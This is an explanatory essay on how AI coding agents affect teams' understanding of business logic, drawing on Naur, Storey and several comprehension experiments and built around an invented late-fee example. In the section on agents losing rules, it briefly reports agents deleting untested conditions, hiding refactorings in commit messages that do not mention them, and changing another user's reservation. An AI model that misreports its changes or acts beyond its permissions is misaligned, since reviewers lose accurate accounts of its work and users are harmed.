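# Keeping human understanding of business logic when AI agents write, review and document software

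## What business logic is and what it means to understand it

Business logic is the part of a computer program that carries out an organisation's own rules, such as who pays a late fee and whether a discount is applied before or after tax. The rest of the program displays screens, stores data and sends it over networks. For decades, programmers learned an organisation's rules while writing this code, often because they had to ask somebody what a rule was. Language models now write, review and document a growing share of the code. An organisation can therefore have software that runs without errors but charges amounts that nobody on its staff can explain. How serious that is depends on what there is to know about a business rule and who knows it.

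### Business rules and the code that carries them out

A business rule is a single statement of what an organisation requires, allows or computes. *Defining Business Rules* (Hay, Kolber and Healy, 2000) reports that a working group of data specialists defined it as "a statement that defines or constrains some aspect of the business". The group distinguished four kinds of rule. Some define a term, such as "overdue". Others state a fact that links terms, such as the fact that a customer can place an order. Constraints forbid or require something, such as a rule that a clerk may not enter a purchase order if the customer's credit rating is too low. Derivations produce one piece of information from another, such as a fee from the age of an invoice.

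The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, tightened its definition of a business rule after *Definition of Business Rule* (Ross, 2015) pointed out a gap in it. The revised definition requires a rule to be "practicable", meaning that people can apply it directly to a case, and "under business jurisdiction". "Treat loyal customers well" is too vague to be practicable. The laws of arithmetic constrain invoices, but they aren't business rules because no company has jurisdiction over them.

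Business logic is the code that carries out such rules. *Presentation Domain Data Layering* (Fowler, 2015) describes the common practice of putting this code, which includes validations and calculations, in its own layer, separate from the code for display and the code for data storage. This separation helps a programmer find the rules but does not make them easy to follow, because a rule and its code have different forms. Hay and colleagues call a rule declarative, meaning that it describes a required or forbidden state but not the steps for getting there. A programmer has to supply those steps, and may spread one rule over several functions or combine several rules in one line.

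Business rules are also harder to reason about than other code. A competent reader can usually work out why a sorting routine does what it does, because its purpose constrains its design. Fowler (2014) observed in *Enterprise Application* that business rules reach the programmer as they stand, and that many began as a special condition a salesperson offered to close one deal. A thousand such deals produce what Fowler called business "illogic". Even a very intelligent reader cannot work out the terms of a deal from the code that implements it. Hay and colleagues noted that analysts often did not articulate an organisation's constraints until they had to turn them into program code, so the code may be the only place where anyone has stated a rule exactly.

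### An invented example: the late fee

Suppose that a company's invoicing program charges 25 euros on invoices that are 30 days overdue. (The company, the program and the figures are invented.) The relevant code reads:

```
if invoice.days_overdue >= 30 and customer.group != "K":
    invoice.add_fee(25)
```

The second half of the condition exempts customers in group K because the company promised them in an old contract that they would never pay late fees. Nobody recorded the contract anywhere, and the code has no comment about it.

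Any programmer can see from the code that group K is exempt from the fee, but not why. The exemption could be a legal promise, a courtesy that expired years ago, a leftover from a test or a mistake, and the line of code would be the same in each case. If a programmer mistakes it for clutter and deletes it, and 120 group K invoices are overdue in a month, the company wrongly charges 120 × 25 = 3,000 euros. The program reports no error, and a test written from the general rule, "25 euros after 30 days", still passes.

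A programmer who knew about the contract would have predicted the damage. In practice, understanding business logic means being able to predict the effect of a change. Programmers call the knowledge that makes this possible a mental model of how the system works and why.

Real projects show the same gap in milder form. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons behind 63 commits (saved sets of code changes, each with a short message) in five open-source Java projects. One commit removed a feature called ALPN from a networking library, and its message gave only the goal, "Dropping ALPN support". The reason was a fault in a version of Android that could crash programs, but a reader had to find a code comment and two old discussion threads to learn that. One of the threads also included the workarounds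 the developers had considered. Across the sample, commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for it and the alternatives appeared more often elsewhere. No single type of document reliably contained everything. These were public projects whose developers discuss their work in writing, but no such discussion exists for the group K exemption.

Developers record some kinds of reasons for code changes less often than others. *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, 2022) used interviews and surveys to divide the reasons for a code change into 15 components. The constraints on a change and the alternatives to it were among the components that developers recorded least often. An old contract is one such constraint. The developers also said that staff changes make reasons hard to find.

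In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed developers at Microsoft, and 66% called understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, the highest figure for any of the 19 problems listed. Of those surveyed, 82% said it took a lot of effort to find out why code is the way it is, and 69% said the same about how it works. Developers read the code first and, if that failed, asked a colleague who might know. They almost never wrote down the answer, and this habit leaves a company with a group K. The percentages are rough, because the surveys covered one company twenty years ago and fewer than one in five of the invited developers replied.

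### Naur's theory building

The best-known account of what those colleagues carried in their heads is older still, and comes from a 1984 lecture by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In the published version, *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, argue for it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for instance, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration and also see that this applies to both a pendulum and a planet.

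Naur then listed what a programmer with the theory of a program can do beyond anything in the documents:

- Explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world the program leaves out. In the late-fee program, this means knowing that "K" stands for the customers under one particular contract.
- Justify each part, that is, say why it is there and why it has that form.
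- Adapt the program to a new demand, by seeing how the demand resembles what the program already does.

The last ability matters most to Naur, because every program in use has to change. Suppose the company replaces its flat fee with interest on late payments. Someone who has the theory will immediately ask whether the old promise covers interest too, whereas the code shows only an exception to a fee that is about to disappear.

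Naur argued from two cases, which he had either witnessed or heard about from people directly involved. In one, group A had written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run), and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the full annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from group A. Even so, group B several times proposed major additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

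The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's staff could easily resolve.

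Naur therefore called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results for years. Its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur wrote that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

Naur offered two anecdotes but no measurements, and he did not compare similar teams with and without the original programmers' help. His claim of strict impossibility rests on a philosophical argument. He held that changing a program well depends on recognising similarities between situations, and that no list of criteria can capture these similarities, any more than it can capture what makes two faces alike. Within a few lines he softened the claim, calling revival costly and warning that the new theory may differ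 from the old one and conflict with the code. The two statements are consistent if only the original theory is impossible to recover and a workable one can still be built.

The late-fee case also shows where the argument is weak. The reason for the group K exemption would fit in one sentence, and that sentence would have prevented the loss. Group B, by contrast, lacked a feel for which changes suited the design, which is much harder to write down. Naur also preferred to discard the text of a dead program and let the new team solve the problem afresh. This may be sound for a compiler, whose job anybody can look up. But in the invoicing program, the unexplained condition is the only trace of the contract, and a team that started afresh would lose it.

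### Storey's three layers and their debts

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, reworks Naur's ideas around the difference between facts that somebody could have written down and an understanding that a team has to build. The paper begins with a student team in an entrepreneurship course that had shipped features quickly for weeks. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and progress had stalled. The students blamed technical debt, the usual name for shortcuts in code that make later changes slow and costly. (Ward Cunningham coined the debt metaphor in 1992.) When Storey looked further with them, they found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together, and that they hadn't written the reasons down.

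Storey's model divides a software system into three layers and assigns a debt to each. The last column applies it to the invented example.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Its debt | In the late-fee program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intent | Requirements, constraints and reasons, in specifications, tests and documents | Intent debt: missing or outdated written goals, constraints and reasons | No document mentions the contract |
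| Code and structure | Source code, architecture and the systems it runs on | Technical debt: shortcuts that make the code hard to change | Perhaps none, since the condition is short and clear |
| Shared understanding | The mental models of developers, managers and others | Cognitive debt: the erosion, over time, of the understanding that a team shares | Nobody can explain group K |

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that some researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in an individual's own mental engagement and skills, and that the term "comprehension debt" is also used. Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean something that belongs to a team and builds up over time. The term is also useful for single developers if it is defined more broadly than Storey defines it, as the gap between what a person or team understands about a system and what their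 work requires them to understand.

The debts make one another worse. A newcomer cannot form an accurate mental model of a system whose purpose nobody documented, and a developer who misunderstands a system is likely to write poor code for it. A team can clean up messy code next year, but Storey argues that reasons are best recorded when people make the decision, because recovering them later can be impossible. The company in the example, for instance, cannot interview a salesperson who has left. Two common ways to write down reasons and rules are decision records and executable specifications. A decision record is a short dated note of a decision, the reason for it and the rejected options. An executable specification is a business rule written as examples or conditions that a machine checks against the code. A specification that a group K invoice carries no fee after 40 days would have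 caught the deletion, but it would not have explained the contract.

Storey's essay proposes a framework and supports it with one classroom story. The students' trouble fits the framework well, but there was no comparison team working without AI, and student projects also stalled before language models existed. Storey acknowledges that cognitive debt is an old problem. Experiments are needed to test the essay's new claim that this debt now accumulates faster and is harder to notice.

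None of this requires one person to understand everything, as Storey says explicitly. Storey had earlier described the theory of a program as fragments spread across many minds, and large software has long worked this way. At Microsoft, LaToza and colleagues found that 93% of developers said they belonged to a core team of two to four people, and 92% saw a clear distinction between their team's code and everybody else's. Almost every team had a "historian" who answered questions about the code, which was efficient until that person left.

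A team needs to know enough about the business logic to do its work. A programmer who edits the late fee needs to know that the exemption is deliberate and whom to ask about it. The account manager needs to know what the contract guarantees, but not the name of the database field. Problems arise when a change or complaint raises a question that no one available can answer.

### From ticket to merged code

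Much of the code in such systems now comes from coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests in a repeated cycle. As *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains, this distinguishes it from older completion assistants, which help a programmer with single lines or blocks. Work typically begins with a ticket, a short written request such as "raise the late fee to 30 euros and simplify the fee code". Software around the model passes it the ticket, and the model responds with a command, perhaps a search for the word "fee". The software runs the command and returns the result, and the model issues the next command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, measured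 in tokens (pieces of words). When a session outgrows the window, compaction replaces its earlier part with a summary. In the simplest arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the cycle ends when the model judges the task complete. The agent or its user then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes to be reviewed before it joins the main version. A reviewer comments on the changes, and somebody corrects them and merges them.

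The reviewer can be an AI agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) studied pull requests in which AI agents took part as both authors and reviewers, although people may have reviewed some of them too. Some teams instead set up a comprehension gate, a rule that nobody may merge a change until a person can explain it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) lists such gates among the measures that practitioners propose.

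In 2006 the developers at Microsoft did nearly all of these steps themselves. The activities in LaToza and colleagues' survey included designing, writing, understanding, editing and testing code, and talking to other people about it. An agent can now do the writing, editing and testing, and most of the reading that used to come first. People still write the ticket and, in many teams, inspect the result. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that agents will end up with the software engineering knowledge and humans with the knowledge of the organisation. In the late fee example, that assumes somebody still knows about the contract. Previously, the programmer would have learned about it by asking what the letter K meant while editing the code.

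## How much developers understand of code an AI wrote for them

Programmers learn about code as a side effect of editing it by hand, and researchers have begun to measure how much they still learn when a model writes it. The researchers ask people to build something small with or without AI, then test what they know about it without AI's help. Several experiments found that people knew less about code a model had written for them than about code they had written themselves, while others found no clear difference on average. In nearly all the experiments, the results varied with how people used the AI.

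### What people learn by writing code

A programmer who writes the late-fee condition by hand has to decide whether the fee is due on day 30 or day 31, because `>=` and `>` give different answers. If the ticket doesn't specify the day, the programmer has to ask somebody. When the program then does something unexpected, such as charging the same invoice twice, the programmer has to work out which belief about the code was wrong. Through this work, the programmer learns why the condition is written as it is and which alternatives fail.

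When a model writes the line, it also chooses between `>=` and `>`, and the user may never notice that there was a choice. The user still has to judge whether the result is acceptable, but they can do that by seeing that the invoice looks plausible, without knowing that day 30 was ever in question.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recorded the screens of 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, as they completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The median participant ran into one error with the assistant and three without it. Errors that came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, were much more common in the group without AI. In a quiz afterwards, with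 no AI allowed, the assistant group averaged about 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 out of 27 points, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about debugging.

Shen and Tamkin concluded that people probably learned the library by running into errors and fixing them on their own. The results fit that explanation, but the study did not randomly assign some people to get more errors than others. Shen and Tamkin could rule out typing as the explanation, because the nine people in the assistant group who retyped the generated code by hand scored no better than the nine who pasted it.

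*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, reports the same process in another experiment. Five participants said in interviews that their own earlier mistakes had helped them find faults later. One said they had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for".

### Own code, generated code and unfamiliar code

Oertel and colleagues built their experiment around that kind of fault-finding. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices under rules that depended on customer type and order size. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition so that an easy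 task would not favour one condition. They also did not tell participants about the test in advance, because people who expect a test study their code more closely than usual.

To test each participant, the researchers planted errors such as a reversed condition or a number changed by one. They planted four in each program the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about. The participant then had to find the errors without help.

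| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per error found (modelled) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times adjust for the task, the order of the tasks and the participants' experience. People found errors about twice as fast in programs they had prompted for as in unfamiliar code, so they evidently knew a good deal about those programs. The difference between generated and self-written code is less certain, because its p-value of 0.043 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. One sentence in the paper says that people were slower with their own code than with unfamiliar code, but the paper's estimates show the opposite.

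The chat model also cut the average time participants needed to write a program from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half. They later spent only half a minute longer searching the generated program for errors than searching their own, so the cognitive debt in this experiment was trivial in terms of time. But they missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and an overlooked error in an invoice calculation can cost money for months.

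People can also find errors from memory alone. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus sign in its place without understanding the formula. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. The researchers acknowledge this problem. In support of their method, participants who rated their understanding of a program higher did find its errors faster.

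In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) separated memory from other kinds of knowledge and found larger losses. They asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half worked with a GPT-4.1 coding agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

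Students who used an agent had trouble recognising their own programs. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, they picked the one from their program 59% of the time, compared with 96% for students who used a chatbot. Guessing would give 50%. On questions about what a piece of code was for, agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86%. The gap was smaller when students had to pick out the names of functions and page elements in their code (70% and 79%).

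On the remaining questions, which were about what would happen to the web page if a line changed, agent users scored 74% and chatbot users 75%. This result complicates the claim that agents harm understanding, because maintaining business logic depends most on predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how a program behaves without learning its code. Chatbot users did worse on these questions than on any other kind, which counts against the first explanation.

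### Extending a program without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, including a reset button and a new way to win. This time both groups had only the restricted chatbot. They did about equally well, although the agent users started with programs that met more of the original requirements.

Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to explain why that head start did not carry over. They estimated that better starting code raised agent users' scores on the extension by about 18 percentage points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. Including a small leftover effect, agent users scored 4 points higher overall, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Among students whose first programs were equally good, agent users scored lower.

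That last comparison may exaggerate the harm. Almost anyone could produce a good first program with the agent, and students' scores on a web programming quiz did not predict who would. Among chatbot users, the stronger students did better, so comparing people with equally good first programs sets strong chatbot users against average agent users. The researchers adjusted for the quiz scores, but 12 multiple-choice questions measure only part of programming skill. The more reliable finding is that the agent gave students a more complete program, but they were no better at extending it.

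Developers who inherit AI-assisted code may find it no harder to change than other code. Borg (2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI, and others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group worked slightly faster on the AI-assisted code, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment did not measure how well the original developers knew their own code. It suggests, though, that a team can lose its knowledge of a program while the code stays readable, which in Storey's terms is cognitive debt without technical debt.

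### Work in existing codebases

In existing programs, where most work on business logic takes place, the average differences in understanding have been small. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two features to a sports website of 3,818 lines, working first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. Their code passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. On questions about the codebase, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

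The fixed order makes this result hard to interpret. The students had already worked in the same code for half an hour before they used Copilot, and this familiarity may have hidden a loss of understanding. Tiredness towards the end of a session of nearly two hours would have had the opposite effect. With 15 students, only a large difference would have been detectable. The experiment does show that getting more done did not teach the students more about the system. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting Copilot's first answer, then got only a third of the points for comprehension.

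Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a larger program, an online shop with nearly 250 files. They asked 21 students to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. About half could use ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension scores were again almost equal, at 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without.

The researchers argue that these averages hide large differences between people, and sorted the students into three types. Eight "AI-steered" students depended on AI even to understand the system and plan the change, and their average comprehension score was 0.36. Ten "understanding-gated" students worked out a plan themselves but needed help to carry it out. They averaged 0.76, about the same as the three "self-sufficient" students, who could do everything alone. When everyone then had to build a similar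 login feature without outside help, only the self-sufficient students finished it.

These types are weaker evidence about the effects of AI than they appear. Alakmeh and colleagues assigned students to types partly based on their comprehension results, so the types were bound to differ in comprehension. And three of the eight AI-steered students were in the group without AI, so using ChatGPT during the experiment cannot have lowered their scores. The types may mostly describe how skilled the students were before the experiment.

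### Prompting and reviewing styles

Almost all of these experiments find that people who use AI in certain ways understand much more than others, but the same doubt applies to this finding. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of their assistant group by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
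| Had it write everything and pasted the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

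People who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. Those who kept handing their errors to the assistant learned least and were the slowest. People who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result had the highest average score, but there were only two of them.

Asking for explanations was not associated with better understanding in every study. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six agent users who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions. The 25 who copied the requirements into the prompt averaged 65%, and the nine who wrote technical instructions, naming the page elements they wanted changed, averaged 74%. (The copiers rank last in the paper's text, but the explanation-seekers score slightly lower in its table.) Perhaps a student who types "First, explain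 the whole project" is already lost, whereas a developer who asks how one function works is not. If so, the way people prompt reflects their prior knowledge as much as their later learning.

The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt. But the careful reviewers had also done better on the web programming quiz before they started. Even they scored lower than the chatbot group, which averaged about 84% across all the questions. In this experiment, reading an agent's changes carefully did not teach people as much as writing the code.

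In the Copilot experiment, students in the top half for comprehension switched from writing code to looking through it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the bottom half. The bottom half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, three times the share of the top half. Oertel and colleagues found that participants were slower to find errors if more of their program came from the model, and slower still if they had also copied much of the task description into their prompts. Ten participants admitted to checking generated code only superficially. One of them described stopping once the tests passed and leaving the rest as "a problem for my future self."

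Participants in these experiments chose their own styles, so strong programmers may simply have picked the better ones. Some evidence from psychology suggests that attention matters in its own right. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments, each with 172 people, in which an external aid did part of the mental work. The aid improved people's immediate performance but lowered their scores on a surprise memory test. The loss almost vanished when people had to use the aid but knew that a test was coming. If the same holds for code, a programmer who expects to have to explain a change will learn more from it, which is one argument for comprehension gates.

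### Does faster work make up for the loss?

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when a model does it, but objects to the conclusions readers drew from Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Shen and Tamkin found no significant time saving, but Goedecke correctly points out that half of the group with the AI assistant had retyped generated code by hand (nine of the 26 retyped it, and four mixed retyping with pasting). Without the retypers, AI users were 25% faster. Excluding people for what they did during the experiment undermines the random assignment, so the 25% is not a reliable estimate. But Oertel and colleagues did find a large time saving, and it would be a mistake to cite Shen and Tamkin as proof that AI saves no time. Goedecke's objection about speed does not affect the quiz scores, because retypers and pasters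 scored about the same.

Goedecke also argues that faster programmers complete more tasks and may learn more in total, even if each task teaches them only three quarters as much. They would need to complete a third more tasks to break even. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four people who delegated everything to AI took 19.5 minutes, and the group without AI took 23. At that rate, they could complete roughly 18% more tasks in the same time, far too few to make up for a quiz score of 39% instead of 67%.

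The results from Oertel and colleagues are more favorable to the argument. Participants found 66.9% of the errors in code they had never seen. Writing the program themselves raised that share by 21.6 percentage points, and prompting an AI to write it raised it by 13.1, or 61% as much. Prompting took 59% as long, so people learned about as much per minute either way.

But an organisation needs more than equal learning per minute. At those speeds, a team that switches to prompting produces about 70% more code in the same hours. If its total knowledge stays the same, it knows each part of the system less well. Somebody needs to know about the exemption for group K in the late-fee program, and a programmer who has instead learned a little about four other subsystems does not.

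Goedecke argues more bluntly that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn about it. A quiz can't settle this argument, because it depends on how often somebody will need the knowledge later. But Goedecke also suggests that engineers may one day have to spend perhaps 20% of their time studying their own codebases. None of these experiments tested whether such study would restore the understanding people lose by not writing the code.

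A final objection is that GPT-4o was already an old model when Shen and Tamkin used it. This probably mattered little for their two tasks, because GPT-4o could write complete and correct solutions to both. Shen and Tamkin expected tools that need less human participation to reduce learning further, and the large losses among Balepur and colleagues' agent users are consistent with this, although the people and the task were different. Oertel and colleagues think a better model could reduce understanding, because users would have fewer mistakes to correct and so learn less, or improve it, because the code might be closer to what they expected and therefore easier to follow. Nobody has measured the loss with the models developers have at the end of 2026, which are far ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, the open model that Oertel and colleagues used.

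### Professionals, large systems and business rules

Three of these experiments included only students, who have less experience to fall back on than the people who maintain a company's invoicing software. Beginners may also lose more from using AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports higher performance, lower retention and reduced ownership in an experiment with 55 novice programmers.

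*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an issue of the engineering managers' newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes an experiment with 69 people, ranging from undergraduates to working professionals. Each participant worked on one programming task with AI and one without, then answered questions about both programs without AI or the internet. AI raised the typical share of the task that people completed from 35% to 84%, but cut the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. Someone who would otherwise answer 90% of the questions correctly would answer about 84% correctly. Professionals and researchers showed a loss too, but there were too few of them to rule out chance, so the experiment offers only limited evidence on whether experience protects against the loss.

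Participants who had used AI could say where in the code something happened about as well as the others, but they did significantly worse when asked why they had implemented something in a particular way. The loss was largest on the task where AI had helped most, writing a set of automatic tests, and the typical score there fell from 100% to 67%. This is concerning because teams usually write executable specifications as tests.

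These experiments did not test large programs or long delays. The largest program had fewer than 250 files, and participants answered questions in the same session as they worked on the code. In a company, developers usually face such questions months later. By then they have also forgotten much of the code they wrote by hand, so the gap between their understanding of that code and of AI-written code might shrink. It might equally grow if developers who never form a clear picture of one part build others on top of it.

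We can learn even less about business rules from these experiments, because participants always received a written description of what their program had to do. Even the invoice calculator, the task closest to business logic, came with a sheet that set out the rules for each type of customer, and participants could check every line against it. Nobody had to discover a rule that was missing from the sheet or find a colleague who remembered it. A programmer could answer every question in these experiments correctly and still delete the exemption for group K, and the account manager who knows about the contract would probably fail them all.

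## Why agents lose older rules: unwritten assumptions and context limits

A coding agent that edits the late-fee program knows nothing about the company except what stands in its instructions and what it finds in the files. When it breaks an old rule, people tend to say that it "lacked context", but that phrase covers three different situations:

- Nobody wrote the rule down. No document mentions the contract with group K, so the agent cannot learn the reason for the exemption however much it reads.
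- The rule is in the code but doesn't look like a rule. The condition `customer.group != "K"` could just as well be a leftover from a test.
- Somebody wrote the rule down, but in a file the agent never opened, or in an instruction that has since dropped out of the text the model works from.

A model that can read more text at once may find the unopened file, but it still won't find the contract.

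### A ticket to simplify the fee code

Suppose the agent receives the ticket "raise the late fee to 30 euros and simplify the fee code". It searches the repository (the project's complete collection of files) for the word "fee" and opens the file with the late-fee function and the file with its tests. The context window now holds the agent's standing instructions, the ticket, the search results and these two files. The model changes 25 to 30. It then looks for something to simplify, and a condition that singles out one customer group, with no comment and no test, is an obvious candidate. The new code reads:

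```
if invoice.days_overdue >= 30:
    invoice.add_fee(30)
```

The agent updates the amount in the tests and runs them. The tests check that an ordinary customer pays the fee after 30 days and nothing after 29, so they all pass. The agent opens a pull request. The next month, the company wrongly charges group K 120 × 30 = 3,600 euros.

A more cautious agent might have kept the condition or asked about it. The example doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, only that an agent can make it while acting reasonably at every step. The pull request may not draw attention to the deletion either. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined refactorings by coding agents, which are changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, and found 36.6% of them in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. In this example, the commit message might be only "Raise late fee to 30 euros".

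*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes an experiment similar to this ticket. The researchers removed pieces of code changes that agents had written, accepting each removal if the project's existing tests and the agent's own tests still passed. This removed about two thirds of the unneeded code. But only 46.3% of the removed pieces were unneeded, and most of the others carried out behaviour that neither set of tests covered. About one change in nine no longer passed the separate tests for its task. The removed pieces were new code, not old business rules, but it is the same mistake to remove code because the tests still pass, since they can't show whether an untested condition matters.

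Agents often write the tests too. Merz, a programmer at a large technology company, complains in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* (2026) that AI-written tests tend to cover only one type of user. This is one person's experience, but such tests would miss group K, which is a second type of user.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied why agents do badly in specialised projects. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the programming tasks they gave it from such projects. They then gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on, so it didn't need to search for any of it. The success rate rose only to about 23%. Having the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned added very little.

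In one failed task, the agent worked on a search system that matches questions with documents by turning both into lists of numbers. The project puts every question into a fixed template before converting it, so the documents need the same template or the matches get worse. The project's code comments and documentation don't include this requirement. The agent's code ran without errors, but it left out the template and passed none of the tests. Nothing in the agent's recorded reasoning suggested that it suspected information was missing.

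DeepSeek-V3.2 is an old model by the end of 2026, and a stronger one might do better on this task, because a reader can work out the rule by comparing the code for questions with the code for documents. The exemption in the group K contract is harder to work out because the code contains nothing to compare it with.

Agents that carry out business tasks, such as changing a customer's reservation, run into unwritten rules as well. *AgenTest* (2026) reports 89 violations of business rules by agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 by agents on Qwen-3.8-Flash. In 45 and 44 of these cases, respectively, neither the agent's instructions nor its tool descriptions stated the rule. The paper treats such a violation as a defect of the whole system, since an agent can't follow a rule that nobody gave it. This is fair for something like group K, but too generous in one of the paper's own examples,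 in which the agent changed another user's reservation, because a new clerk would know not to do that without being told.

In a demonstration by CoreStory, which sells a tool for extracting business rules from code, a ticket asked an agent to add a 25% promotional discount to an open-source web shop (Smith, 2026, *CoreStory V3 Gives Coding Agents the Business Rules Their Tickets Leave Out*). The agent took the discount off the order total, but another part of the program still calculated tax on the full price. A 100-dollar order with 10% tax came to 85 dollars instead of 82.50, and the agent made this mistake in all five attempts. The error is easy to overlook, but the example doesn't show how common such errors are, because CoreStory deliberately picked tickets that agents fail for its tests.

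### Rules in the code that do not look like rules

The best independent evidence on business rules comes from *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), a study in which Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, rewrote 12 features of a shopping mall management program in a modern language. The program is over twenty years old, has more than 200 client companies and runs on Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft no longer supports. For each feature, the agent received the complete old code, written instructions and a single prompt, then worked without human help.

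Alves, who maintains the old program, went through its code by hand and listed 160 rules in these features, counting every validation, calculation and restriction. The new code kept 110 of them, or 69%. A second engineer checked the same list independently and also counted 110, though the two disagreed about 11 individual rules.

| Features | Rules in the old code | Rules the new code kept |
|---|---|---|
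| Six simple features | 40 | 33 (83%) |
| Four of medium complexity | 61 | 52 (85%) |
| Two complex features | 59 | 25 (42%) |

The size of the context window can't explain these losses. The largest feature has about 12,000 lines of code, or about 120,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a line, and the model's window holds a million tokens.

Where a rule sat in the code mattered more. In three of the medium features, the rules sat together in well-organised parts of the program, and the agent kept 92% to 95% of them. In the fourth, programmers had scattered the rules across the code that handles clicks and entries on a form, and the agent kept half. Even in the small feature for managing brands, with 926 lines and six rules, the agent dropped a database query condition, `IdMarca > 0`, that kept invalid brands off a list. Alves and colleagues conclude that the agent carried over explicit rules,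 such as a check that rejects a duplicate code, and overlooked implicit ones in optional parameters, settings and query filters.

Some of the lost rules were important. When a user submits a purchase request, the old program can e-mail the managers who must approve it, and the request stays pending until they do. The new program saved the request but never contacted anyone.

The researchers also checked 171 database operations. Across rules and operations, the agent failed on 100 items. It implemented six of these incorrectly and left out the other 94. A reviewer can spot a wrong condition by reading the new code, but has to know the old program to notice that a condition is missing.

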